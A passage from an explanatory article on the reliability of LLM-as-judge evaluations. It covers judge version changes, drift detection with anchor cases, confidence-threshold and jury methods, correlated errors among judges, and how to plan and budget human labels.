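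| Change of judge | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed | Amount beyond repeat-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average shift in scores is a poor guide to how much replacing a judge matters. Gemma had the smallest average shift but the largest change in selection beyond noise. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, and these changes largely cancelled in the average. It was also much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Adding a constant to the old scores can't reproduce these changes, and even a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual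 proposals' scores changed.

Mistral Small 3.2 failed differently. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them. This problem wasn't visible in its explanations, which discussed the specifics of each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and on code reviews the same version could still tell good work from bad. A bias profile therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and task for which it was measured.

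Zhang and Yang suggest an audit before switching to a new version of a judge. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of cases of known quality, called anchors, and has both versions score them. If the new version gives most anchors the same score as each other, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If the anchors' order differs more between the two versions than between two runs of one version, old and new scores aren't comparable, and the evaluator has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, a correction learned from the anchors may be enough.

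The researchers set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two more replacements. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 SD stricter on the larger pool, where the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 33% of proposals. A correction learned from the anchors reduced that to 19%. The audit's classification of the change was right, but its estimate of the size was too low. In the other replacement, DeepSeek's more capable model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its faster one, so newer or stronger judges are not always stricter.

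Remeasuring the bias costs less when the judge changes than when the system under test changes. The stored answers and their reference labels are still valid, so, as Fiedler notes, the evaluator can measure the new judge's errors on the same calibration set without paying for more labels. A new system produces new answers, which have no reference labels yet.

### Changes nobody announces

An evaluator who switches to a new judge knows to measure its biases again. But a judge can also change without the evaluator noticing, such as when a provider updates the model under the same name or a colleague edits the judge's instructions. If a product's score then falls, the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

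*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors with human labels to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product. While the judge scores the product's new answers, it rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on them changes, the judge must have changed.

The usual way to check whether the gap has moved by more than chance is to run a test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's experiments this method raised one in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the gap has moved, and reaching $20 triggers an alarm. If the gap hasn't moved, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most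 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The threshold is higher when the judge scores several criteria.

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off before the judge alarm. Li therefore waits for a set number of further cases before attributing the product alarm to a change in the product. If the anchors trigger the judge alarm in that time, Li attributes it to the judge instead.

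Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted the scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Stricter instructions were harder to handle because they also set off the alarm for the product. With a wait of 300 cases, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries.

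Li's results show that anchors can detect an unannounced update, but because Li made both changes deliberately, the results do not show how often providers make one. Some providers reduce the risk by offering dated versions of their models. But Zhang and Yang point out that a judge is certain to stay the same only if the evaluator holds its weights.

Anchors also can't detect every drop in a judge's accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with human graders because users behave differently, the rules for good answers change or new kinds of cases arrive. If a product's mistakes become harder to spot, the judge will miss more of them but its scores on the old anchors won't change, so detecting the problem requires new labels on recent answers.

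## Can an evaluator decide case by case when to trust the judge?

An evaluator can decide case by case by accepting a verdict only when the judge's confidence is high. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to limit the average error among the accepted verdicts. But because the limit applies only to the average, a judge can meet it and still be wrong most of the time in one condition. Judges often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

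In the earlier example, the evaluator sent every long answer to a human. This condition-based rule is easy to apply, but it discards correct verdicts, since the judge was right about 740 of the 1,000 long answers.

The evaluator could keep some of those verdicts by using a confidence threshold. Each verdict gets a score meant to show how likely it is to be correct, and the evaluator accepts those above the threshold. If the score separated correct from incorrect verdicts perfectly, the evaluator could keep all 740 correct ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the accepted verdicts on long answers would still be about 74% correct.

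### How "Trust or Escalate" works

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a confidence rule for judges that choose between two answers. The evaluator first picks a target, such as 80% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.

1. Simulate several annotators. The prompt shows the judge five past choices by one person and asks which answer that person would prefer in the new case. The evaluator repeats this with examples from four other people. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the verdict is A and the confidence is their average, 0.80.
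2. Collect labels. In the main experiments, the calibration set had 500 comparisons with human labels.
3. Test a very high threshold. Suppose 100 labelled cases pass it and the judge disagrees with people on 14 of them. The true rate could be higher than 14%, so the evaluator calculates an upper bound, which is about 19.5% here. That is below 20%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements the bound would be about 20.6%, and it would fail.
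4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the bound passes 20%. A lower threshold lets in more cases, which makes the bound tighter. With 400 accepted cases, 68 disagreements (17%) would still pass.
5. Escalate the rest. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. The evaluator sets it using only the labelled cases that the first judge left undecided. If no judge is confident enough, the case gets no automatic verdict.

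With several judges, the evaluator divides the 10% risk equally among them, so each threshold has to pass a stricter test. The method then guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce thresholds that meet the target on new cases. This holds however poor the judges are, though a poor judge will decide few cases. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the kind of cases the judges will face.

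The upper bound in step 3 is essential. Jung and colleagues tested the method without it on a set of summaries, with a target of 90%. They chose the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the labelled cases. With that threshold, GPT-4 met the target on new cases in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full method met it in 90.8% of splits and decided almost as many cases (56% compared with 58%).

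Simulated annotators improve the judge's confidence estimates mostly by showing it examples and averaging several answers, and only a little by imitating real people. When GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability in the ordinary way on the AlpacaEval benchmark, its confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average. Simulated annotators cut this gap to 9.5 points, and it still fell to 11.3 when the researchers replaced the people's choices in the examples with random ones.

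### What it achieved

The best-known result is from Chatbot Arena, where the method reached over 80% agreement with people while deciding 79% of the comparisons. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now far out of date. The table shows a cheaper version with one simulated annotator and the same 80% target.

| Judges | Agreement with people | Share decided | Runs that met the target | Cost (GPT-4 alone = 1) |
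|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, deciding everything | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, then Mixtral-8×7B, then GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.13 |

The judges in the last row don't include GPT-4, so weak judges can meet the same target as strong ones if the evaluator accepts fewer of their verdicts. The saving in cost is much larger than the gain in agreement. Agreement is only about 2.5 points higher than with GPT-4 alone, and the evaluator gives up more than a fifth of the verdicts to get it.

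Adding more simulated annotators isn't worth the cost. With a target of 85%, using five instead of one raised the share of cases decided from 60.9% to 63.2%, but more than quadrupled the cost, to 2.8 times that of a single GPT-4 verdict per case.

Jung and colleagues also randomly divided the AI systems in Chatbot Arena into two groups. They set the thresholds on comparisons within one group and tested them on the other. The method still met its 80% target in over 90% of runs, and decided 72% of cases. This is encouraging, but two random groups of systems tend to resemble each other, so the test is much easier than moving to a new subject, where the judges Afrin and Shihab studied often lost their calibration.

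### A later test

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) report a confidence score that works better than simulated annotators and needs only two runs. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the evaluator averages the two probabilities it gives each answer, so a verdict that depends on position gets a lower score. For example, if the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.70.

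Across two judges and three datasets, the AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.59 to 0.69 for simulated annotators and 0.69 to 0.81 for the two-order score. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing. The two-order score needs the judge's probabilities, so it doesn't work directly with judges that return only text.

SCOPE also sets the threshold less cautiously. With an error limit of 10%, each right verdict among the accepted labelled cases counts as −0.1 and each wrong one as +0.9, and the total has to be −1 or lower. If 200 cases pass the threshold, the rule allows 19 errors:

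181 × (−0.1) + 19 × 0.9 = −18.1 + 17.1 = −1.0

The upper bound from *Trust or Escalate*, with one judge and a 10% risk, would allow only 14. SCOPE accepts more verdicts, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error at or below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, so the error may exceed 10% with the one set an evaluator has.

In tests with a 10% limit on errors, the share of cases the judge decided ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with known preferences. The 98% was easy to reach because that judge was wrong only 10.6% of the time to begin with and could meet the limit by leaving out very few cases. With a 5% limit, Qwen2.5-7B decided less than 2% of MT-Bench and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only 7%, so an evaluator who needs very reliable verdicts may get very few of them.

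Researchers have since extended such guarantees beyond pairwise comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) presents a method for choosing among several answers. The method first narrows them to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then either picks one or abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies an error limit to verdicts on factual answers when the judge has no reference answer.

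### What an average guarantee leaves out

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases under a target of 80% agreement with people. It agrees with them 92% of the time on 800 of the cases, but only 45% of the time on the other 200, which are all in one subject.

(800 × 0.92 + 200 × 0.45) / 1,000 = (736 + 90) / 1,000 = 82.6%

The target is met, but in the weak subject the evaluator would do better tossing a coin. The thresholds alone can't prevent this, because a judge may be confidently wrong. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, emotional tone and invented citations changed even high-probability verdicts.

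Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with the majority choice 81.5% of the time on cases their method left undecided, compared with 90.2% on cases it decided, so the method tended to set aside cases that people also found hard. The difference in length between the two answers was almost the same in both groups, which the researchers took as a sign that the method doesn't rely on superficial features. It also means the method wasn't filtering out comparisons between answers of unequal length, where a judge with a length bias would be most likely to go wrong.

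A guarantee for each condition requires its own threshold, with enough labelled cases above it. Even if the judge makes no errors, the evaluator needs 11 accepted labelled cases before the bound falls below 20%. If the judge disagrees with people 14% of the time, the evaluator needs about 100. If there are ten conditions, and each has a 10% risk of missing the target, the chance that at least one misses it could be as high as 65%. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the evaluator can allow each condition only a 1% risk. This raises the requirement from about 100 accepted labelled cases per condition to about 250, or about 2,500 for all ten, plus the labelled cases that fall below the thresholds.

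In the subject with 45% agreement, probably no threshold would pass, so every case would go to a human. That is the right outcome, but it requires the evaluator to have identified that subject as a condition. Five subjects, three languages and two lengths already make 30 combinations, and a judge may be weak in only one of them.

It takes far fewer labels to find a condition where the judge is unreliable than to certify that it is reliable in one. If 400 labelled cases pass a common threshold, and 80 of them are in the weak subject with 45% agreement, the 95% confidence interval for that subject is about 34% to 56%, well below the target. I'd always break down the accepted cases by condition, since this needs no extra labels.

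The decided cases also aren't a fair sample for comparing systems. If the judge decides 80% of comparisons, and system A wins 70% of those and 45% of the rest, A's true win rate is 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 45 = 65%. Reporting only the decided cases would overstate it by five points. An evaluator needs human labels for at least a random sample of the undecided cases to get the overall rate.

### Choosing judges for each case

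An evaluator with several judges can decide case by case which ones to trust. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called Jury-on-Demand that learns to do this from human labels. For each of ten judges, and for each criterion, a small statistical model predicts whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. It uses features of the text, such as length, reading difficulty and topic. The system then selects the judges predicted to be most reliable for that case and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability. In effect, it learns a bias profile for each judge without anyone having to list the conditions.

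The researchers tested the system on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each method's ranking matched the human one, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning unrelated ones. In judging whether answers stuck to their sources, the system scored 0.68. Combining all ten judges with the same weights for every case scored 0.65, the best single judge 0.63 and a plain average 0.58. Choosing case by case was better, but using the same weights throughout already gave most of the gain over the plain average. The advantage varied between datasets. On one set of answers judged for completeness, the system beat the best single judge by 0.54 to 0.42, and on another by only 0.44 to 0.43.

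Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as the other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, often giving top marks to answers that went beyond their sources. The selection system learned to avoid it for long answers and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. But every judge did worse on long answers, and so did the jury. Selection helps when one judge is strong where another is weak, but if all of them are weak, the evaluator needs a human.

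The predictions could help identify those cases, since even the top judges had lower predicted reliability when the jury went wrong. But the predictions carried over only partly to subjects outside the training data, so, like a threshold, they need new labels for each new subject.

### Having one judge check another

An evaluator who cannot replace a judge, because of cost or a contract, may still be able to add a second one. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave an "auditor" the first judge's reasoning and answer and asked it to make its own decision. The tasks were exam questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. Each prompt also contained one of four misleading cues: a claim that most people chose a particular option, a claim that experts recommended it, an irrelevant remark about it, or the user's opinion that it was right.

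Nine models working alone had accuracies from 50.5% (DeepSeek-V3 with the expert cue) to 97.0% (Kimi-K2.5 with the irrelevant remark). The table shows the results when different auditors checked Qwen2.5-72B and, in the last row, when Kimi-K2.5 answered alone.

| Accuracy with a misleading cue | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
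| Checked by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Checked by GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Checked by MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Checked by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Checked by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

A model that resists a bias well isn't necessarily good at correcting it in another model. With the majority cue, Kimi-K2.5 scored 87.5% alone but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning, far below what either model scored alone. A persuasive wrong explanation may have caused the drop, but a problem with the prompt could have a similar effect, and the study doesn't show which it was.

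Wang and colleagues therefore chose an auditor separately for each cue, using half of the cases to choose and the other half to test. They chose GPT-4o for the first three cues and GLM-5 for the user's opinion. Accuracy averaged 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited every cue and 80.5% with no auditor. But Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% over all the cases, so an evaluator who was free to replace Qwen could have done as well with one model and no auditing. The same was true when the models chose between two answers and the user stated a preference. GPT-4o raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0% as an auditor, but scored 58.5% alone.

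The method also assumes that the evaluator knows which cue is present. An evaluator who knows this may find it simpler to delete the cue. Each figure in the table comes from about 200 cases and has no reported confidence interval, so differences of less than about five points could be due to chance.

### Using consensus in place of human labels

All of these methods need human labels. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid them by using the average opinion of ten judges as the target. The judges compared answers from ten AI systems, and each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A small neural network learned to adjust the weight of each comparison so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average. One of its inputs was each answer's similarity to the judge's own, which is a clue to self-preference.

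On 100 new prompts with human labels, the typical spread between the judges' ratings of a system fell from 194 points to 71 after the adjustment. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Judges had rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings, and this range narrowed to between 15% below and 4% above.

This works well for biases that differ between judges. If each judge favours its own answers, averaging ten judges largely cancels out those biases, and moving an outlying judge towards the average makes it more accurate. But the method can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer wordy answers, it might even strengthen that preference by moving the other judges towards the majority. The spread between judges would still shrink, so an evaluator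 without human labels would see only an improvement.

### Judges share their mistakes

How far an evaluator can rely on consensus depends on how often judges are wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about what follows from a short text. A hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer served as the reference label. Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors and used it to calculate an effective number of judges:

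effective number = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent, but 29 were. People disagreed a lot on some of the questions, though, so not every shared "error" was clearly a mistake. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an evaluator needs labels to know which judge is best.

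The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three leading models in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the six are those three plus three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
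|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 leading and 5 small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help. Errors correlated at 0.42 among leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Adding the five small models doubled the effective number because they made different mistakes, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but not how good that evidence is.

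Some of the correlation between very accurate judges may come from wrong reference labels. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 4% of cases, independently, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong about 8% of the time, as the leading models did. Because all three judges conflict with the same wrong labels, their errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues showed that wrong labels had little effect on the correlation in a panel of small models, but small models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels barely change it.

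When judges share errors, an evaluator can also be too confident in a comparison between systems. In one test, ten judges voted on 100 pairs, giving 1,000 votes. Treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of repeated samples. Treating each pair as one observation, which is correct because adding judges does not add pairs, did so in only 52%.

An evaluator can still use agreement between judges as a confidence score, but has to use labeled data to measure how often unanimous verdicts are right, because this can't be calculated from the number of judges. In Kohli's main dataset, accepting only unanimous verdicts would have decided 32% of the questions with an error rate of about 9%.

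### How a testing company combined human and machine scores

Essay scoring has an older solution, in which a person and a machine check each other. ETS, which runs the GRE (an admissions test for graduate schools) and the TOEFL (a test of English), has used a program called e-rater since the late 1990s. E-rater measures essay features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them with fixed weights.

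*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that e-rater and human raters gave very similar scores to most groups of test-takers. But e-rater tended to score essays from mainland China higher than people did, and essays by African American test-takers lower. Good overall agreement hid these differences, just as a guarantee that holds on average can hide a subject on which the judge does poorly.

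ETS combined the scores differently in the two tests. In the GRE, a person scored every essay and e-rater served as a check. The person's score stood unless e-rater's was too far from it, in which case a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. In the TOEFL, e-rater's score counted towards the result along with the human score, and another person scored the essay if the two were too far apart.

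Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that the GRE's checking procedure had kept the group differences from affecting test-takers' scores. In principle, though, some of the machine's bias can affect the final score even when the machine's score isn't counted in it. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and human raters give it a 3 a quarter of the time, a 4 half the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. The machine underrates this group and gives the essay 3.5. A second person rates the essay if the first rater's score differs from the machine's by more than one point. This happens only when the first score is a 5, and averaging the two human scores then lowers it to 4.5 on average. Because only the high scores are rechecked, the average result is 3.875 instead of 4.

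That is a quarter of the machine's half-point error. If the machine's score also counted for half when no second person was involved, the result would be 3.81. Sending a random sample of essays to a second person, whatever the machine's score, would show how much of the bias remained in the final scores.

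## How should an evaluation be planned and reported when the bias profile is unstable?

An evaluator who can't rely on an old bias profile has to pay for new reference labels. A few hundred are enough to correct an overall score, but far too few to check the judge in every combination of subject and system. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the test which claims the labels should support. It's usually better to use them to correct the scores than to try to show that the judge is fair.

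### The procedure

1. State the claim. "System A is better than system B" is a ranking, and "system A is right 60% of the time" is a level. The evaluator also decides whether the claim covers the whole test or each subject separately, and how small a difference would matter.
2. List the conditions before seeing any results. The list should include every condition the claim mentions and any feature, such as answer length, on which the systems clearly differ.
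3. Keep separate cases for tuning the judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo counts even an informal prompt change as cheating if it follows a look at the cases that will later supply the correction. The judge would then look better on those cases than it is elsewhere.
4. Draw cases for human labelling at random within each condition. To compare systems, graders label every system's answer to the same questions, without knowing which system wrote which.
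5. Measure the judge in each condition, using its sensitivity, its specificity and the average difference between human and judge.
6. Correct, escalate or withhold. If the judge is informative in a condition, the evaluator corrects the score there. If it isn't, people grade those cases or a random sample of them. If that costs too much, or the interval is still too wide, the evaluator reports no result for that condition.

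Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken the claim when the judge's measured error rates look bad, and warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate. Evaluators can follow this advice more easily if they have fixed the cut-offs in advance.

The claim being tested determines which conditions need their own labels. For an overall comparison of two systems, a random sample from each is enough, because prediction-powered inference corrects the average error whatever its cause. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on a tool that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A new version wrote more concisely and was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge rewarded length and scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correction with 15 labelled transcripts per version put the new version 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), without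 anyone having to identify length as the cause. However, the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated draws, so 15 labels per version were often too few.

A claim about each subject needs labels in each subject. Most importantly, the evaluator should choose which conditions to test before seeing the results. If an evaluator tests the judge in 32 combinations at the 5% level, there is an 81% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Someone who chooses the conditions afterwards can nearly always find one in which the judge seems unfair to a system they favour. A pattern found later may be real, but confirming it requires new labels.

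### What the labels cost

On long answers in the running example, the human-minus-judge difference averages −0.14, as before, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift in this difference with a test at the 5% level:

labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49² / shift²

| Goal on long answers | Labels |
|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 14 points | 96 |
| Detect a shift of 10 points | about 190 |
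| Detect a shift of 5 points | about 750 |
| Detect a shift of 14 points in each of 32 cells (8 subjects × 4 systems) | 3,072 |
| The same, adjusted for running 32 tests | about 6,300 |

These figures apply when the old value is known exactly. If it was estimated from a sample the same size as the new one, each sample needs twice as many labels.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough to compute a correction, but a test using them would miss a 14-point shift on long answers about two-thirds of the time, so finding no change is weak evidence that the old profile still holds. An evaluator would need about 1,000 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that the bias is within 5 points of its old value, even if the bias hadn't changed.

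Checking that a judge treats two systems equally takes about as many human labels as comparing the systems' accuracy without a judge, because the human-minus-judge difference on long answers varies about as much as the human labels do. In either case, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,500 labels per system. Using the labels for a PPI++ correction reduces the number needed to detect the accuracy difference to about 1,200.

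A judge's verdicts on the same answer are not independent labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that one mistake can affect verdicts on many criteria. If a judge grades 100 answers on five criteria, and its errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.4, the 500 verdicts contain about as much information as 192 independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend computing confidence intervals by resampling whole answers instead of individual verdicts.

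An answer may also need labels from more than one person. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, found that three annotations per item were enough in practice, and that models that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology that recommends more than ten raters per item. The two figures differ partly because they serve different goals. The Google study recommends many items with few raters each when the reference label is a majority vote, and more raters per item when the evaluation should capture the range of opinion. If the goal is to estimate average accuracy, the money is usually better spent on more answers.

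### Splitting 200 labels

If short and long answers are equally common, the best split gives each condition labels in proportion to the uncertainty left after the judge has helped. With PPI++ and a very large number of judge verdicts, the remaining standard deviation is 0.255 for short answers and 0.438 for long ones:

short answers: 200 × 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.438) ≈ 74

long answers: 200 − 74 = 126

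The corrected accuracy for the whole mix then has a 95% margin of error of 4.8 percentage points. Without the judge, 200 human labels would give a margin of 6.8 points, and it would take about 400 to reach 4.8. Most of the benefit is on short answers, where using the judge reduces the margin from 11.2 points to 5.8, compared with a reduction from 8.6 to 7.7 on long answers.

An equal split would have given a margin of 5.0 points overall, so the best split saves only about 14 labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also found modest savings, from about 2% to 12.9% depending on how much the judge's quality differed between two groups. But a bad split can require many more labels. In one of Kim's examples, 94 labels, with 33 in the group where the judge was good and 61 in the other, gave the same precision as 200 human labels alone. Reaching that precision took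 195 labels when 150 were in the group where the judge was good and 45 in the other.

Kim also gives a formula for the total number of labels. If *n** is the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge, N is the number of answers the judge scores, and R² is the squared correlation between judge and human:

labels = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

A margin of 5 points takes 369 human labels without a judge when accuracy is 60%. If the judge scores 1,000 answers, the formula gives these requirements:

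| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Labels with 1,000 judge verdicts | 137 | 319 |
| Labels with a very large number of verdicts | 100 | 295 |

The squared correlation is also a convenient measure of whether the judge is worth using. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. In the mixed data it is 0.43, which seems good enough, but on long answers it is at Arawjo's lower cutoff. An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation for each condition.

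The evaluator can't know the correlation before collecting labels, so they have to estimate it from a pilot or a similar judge. Suppose a pilot gives 0.4 for long answers, but the true value is 0.2. The evaluator would buy about 220 labels to get a 5-point margin, but the actual margin would be 5.8 points. That is tolerable if the plan allows for a second batch of labels, drawn the same way, and specifies in advance when to buy it.

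A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. If judge and human agree on all 30 labelled cases, the judge could still be wrong on nearly 10% of the rest, but the correction would treat it as flawless. For pass-or-fail grading, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to each condition, one the judge wrongly passes and one it wrongly fails, and disclosing this. The two errors cancel, so the average error stays at zero, but the interval widens.

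### Fewer conditions

Merging the eight subjects into two groups would reduce the 32 cells to eight and the labels needed from 3,072 to 768. But a group's average bias may not match the bias in any of its subjects. Suppose the judge overstates accuracy by 2 points in three subjects and by 14 in a fourth. The average is 5, and subtracting it leaves the fourth subject 9 points too high and the others 3 points too low. These errors don't matter for a claim about the whole group, provided the labels are a random sample of it, but they rule out claims about individual subjects.

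It's also hard to know which conditions to group together. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), the company's account of its own benchmark, reports that judges picked shorter answers on a task called claim refinement and longer ones on a task called factual claim refinement. The longer answers may have been better on one task and worse on the other, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the bias changed. But it is a reason not to merge two tasks just because their names are similar.

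Another way to use fewer labels is to measure subjects and systems separately instead of every combination. Twelve labels in each of the 32 cells make 384 in total, or 48 per subject and 96 per system. The evaluator can then estimate the judge's leniency for system B in chemistry by adding its leniency in chemistry to its leniency to system B. This works only if the judge treats system B much the same in every subject. It didn't in Fiedler's tests, where the gap in J between the two systems was more than twice as large in biology as in maths.

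### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a separate estimate for each cell and one estimate for all of them. It pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the cell has few labels:

pooled estimate = k × cell's own estimate + (1 − k) × overall average

k = variation between cells / (variation between cells + sampling variance of one cell)

Suppose each of the 32 cells has 30 labels, 960 in all. Each cell's estimated bias then has a standard error of about 9 points. If the true biases have a standard deviation of 8 points across cells, k is 64 / (64 + 80) = 0.44. If the judge seems to overstate accuracy by 30 points in one cell and by 14 on average, the pooled estimate for that cell is 0.44 × 30 + 0.56 × 14 = 21 points. Pooling reduces the typical error from 9 points to 6, as if each cell had 68 labels instead of 30.

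However, if the judge overstates that cell by 30 points, the pooled correction leaves 9 of those points in the score. Pooling improves the estimates on average but allows larger errors in unusual cells, which may be the ones the evaluator most needs to find. It also depends on an estimate of how much the cells really differ, and 32 noisy measurements give only a rough one. Pooling is reasonable for correcting many cells at once but poor for certifying a single cell, so a safety evaluator who cares about the worst cell should use that cell's own labels and buy more of them.

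NIST, the US standards agency, used statistical models that can pool in this way to analyse the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its report, AI 800-3, found that these statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The report dealt with the accuracy of the systems under test, so its approach still needs testing on the errors of a judge.

### Fixed judges and standing sets of cases

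Using one version of a judge throughout an evaluation prevents an update to the judge from being mistaken for a change in the systems being evaluated. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an AI evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model they compare. But consistency doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge is much less accurate on one system, as in Fiedler's biology test. The provider may also retire the judge version. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, and recommends recording the provider and settings.

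When the judge changes, the evaluator can rerun a standing set of labelled cases, like the anchors described earlier. Fiedler notes that guidance from the software company LangChain and from Microsoft already recommends this. Rerunning the same cases also reduces the number needed to detect a shift. Suppose a new version changes 10% of verdicts and is 5 points more lenient overall. Because both versions grade the same answers, about 300 cases are enough to detect the shift, compared with about 750 new labels to detect it from human-minus-judge differences. The human labels are the same for both versions, so they aren't needed to detect the shift, but they are needed to tell whether the new version is more accurate.

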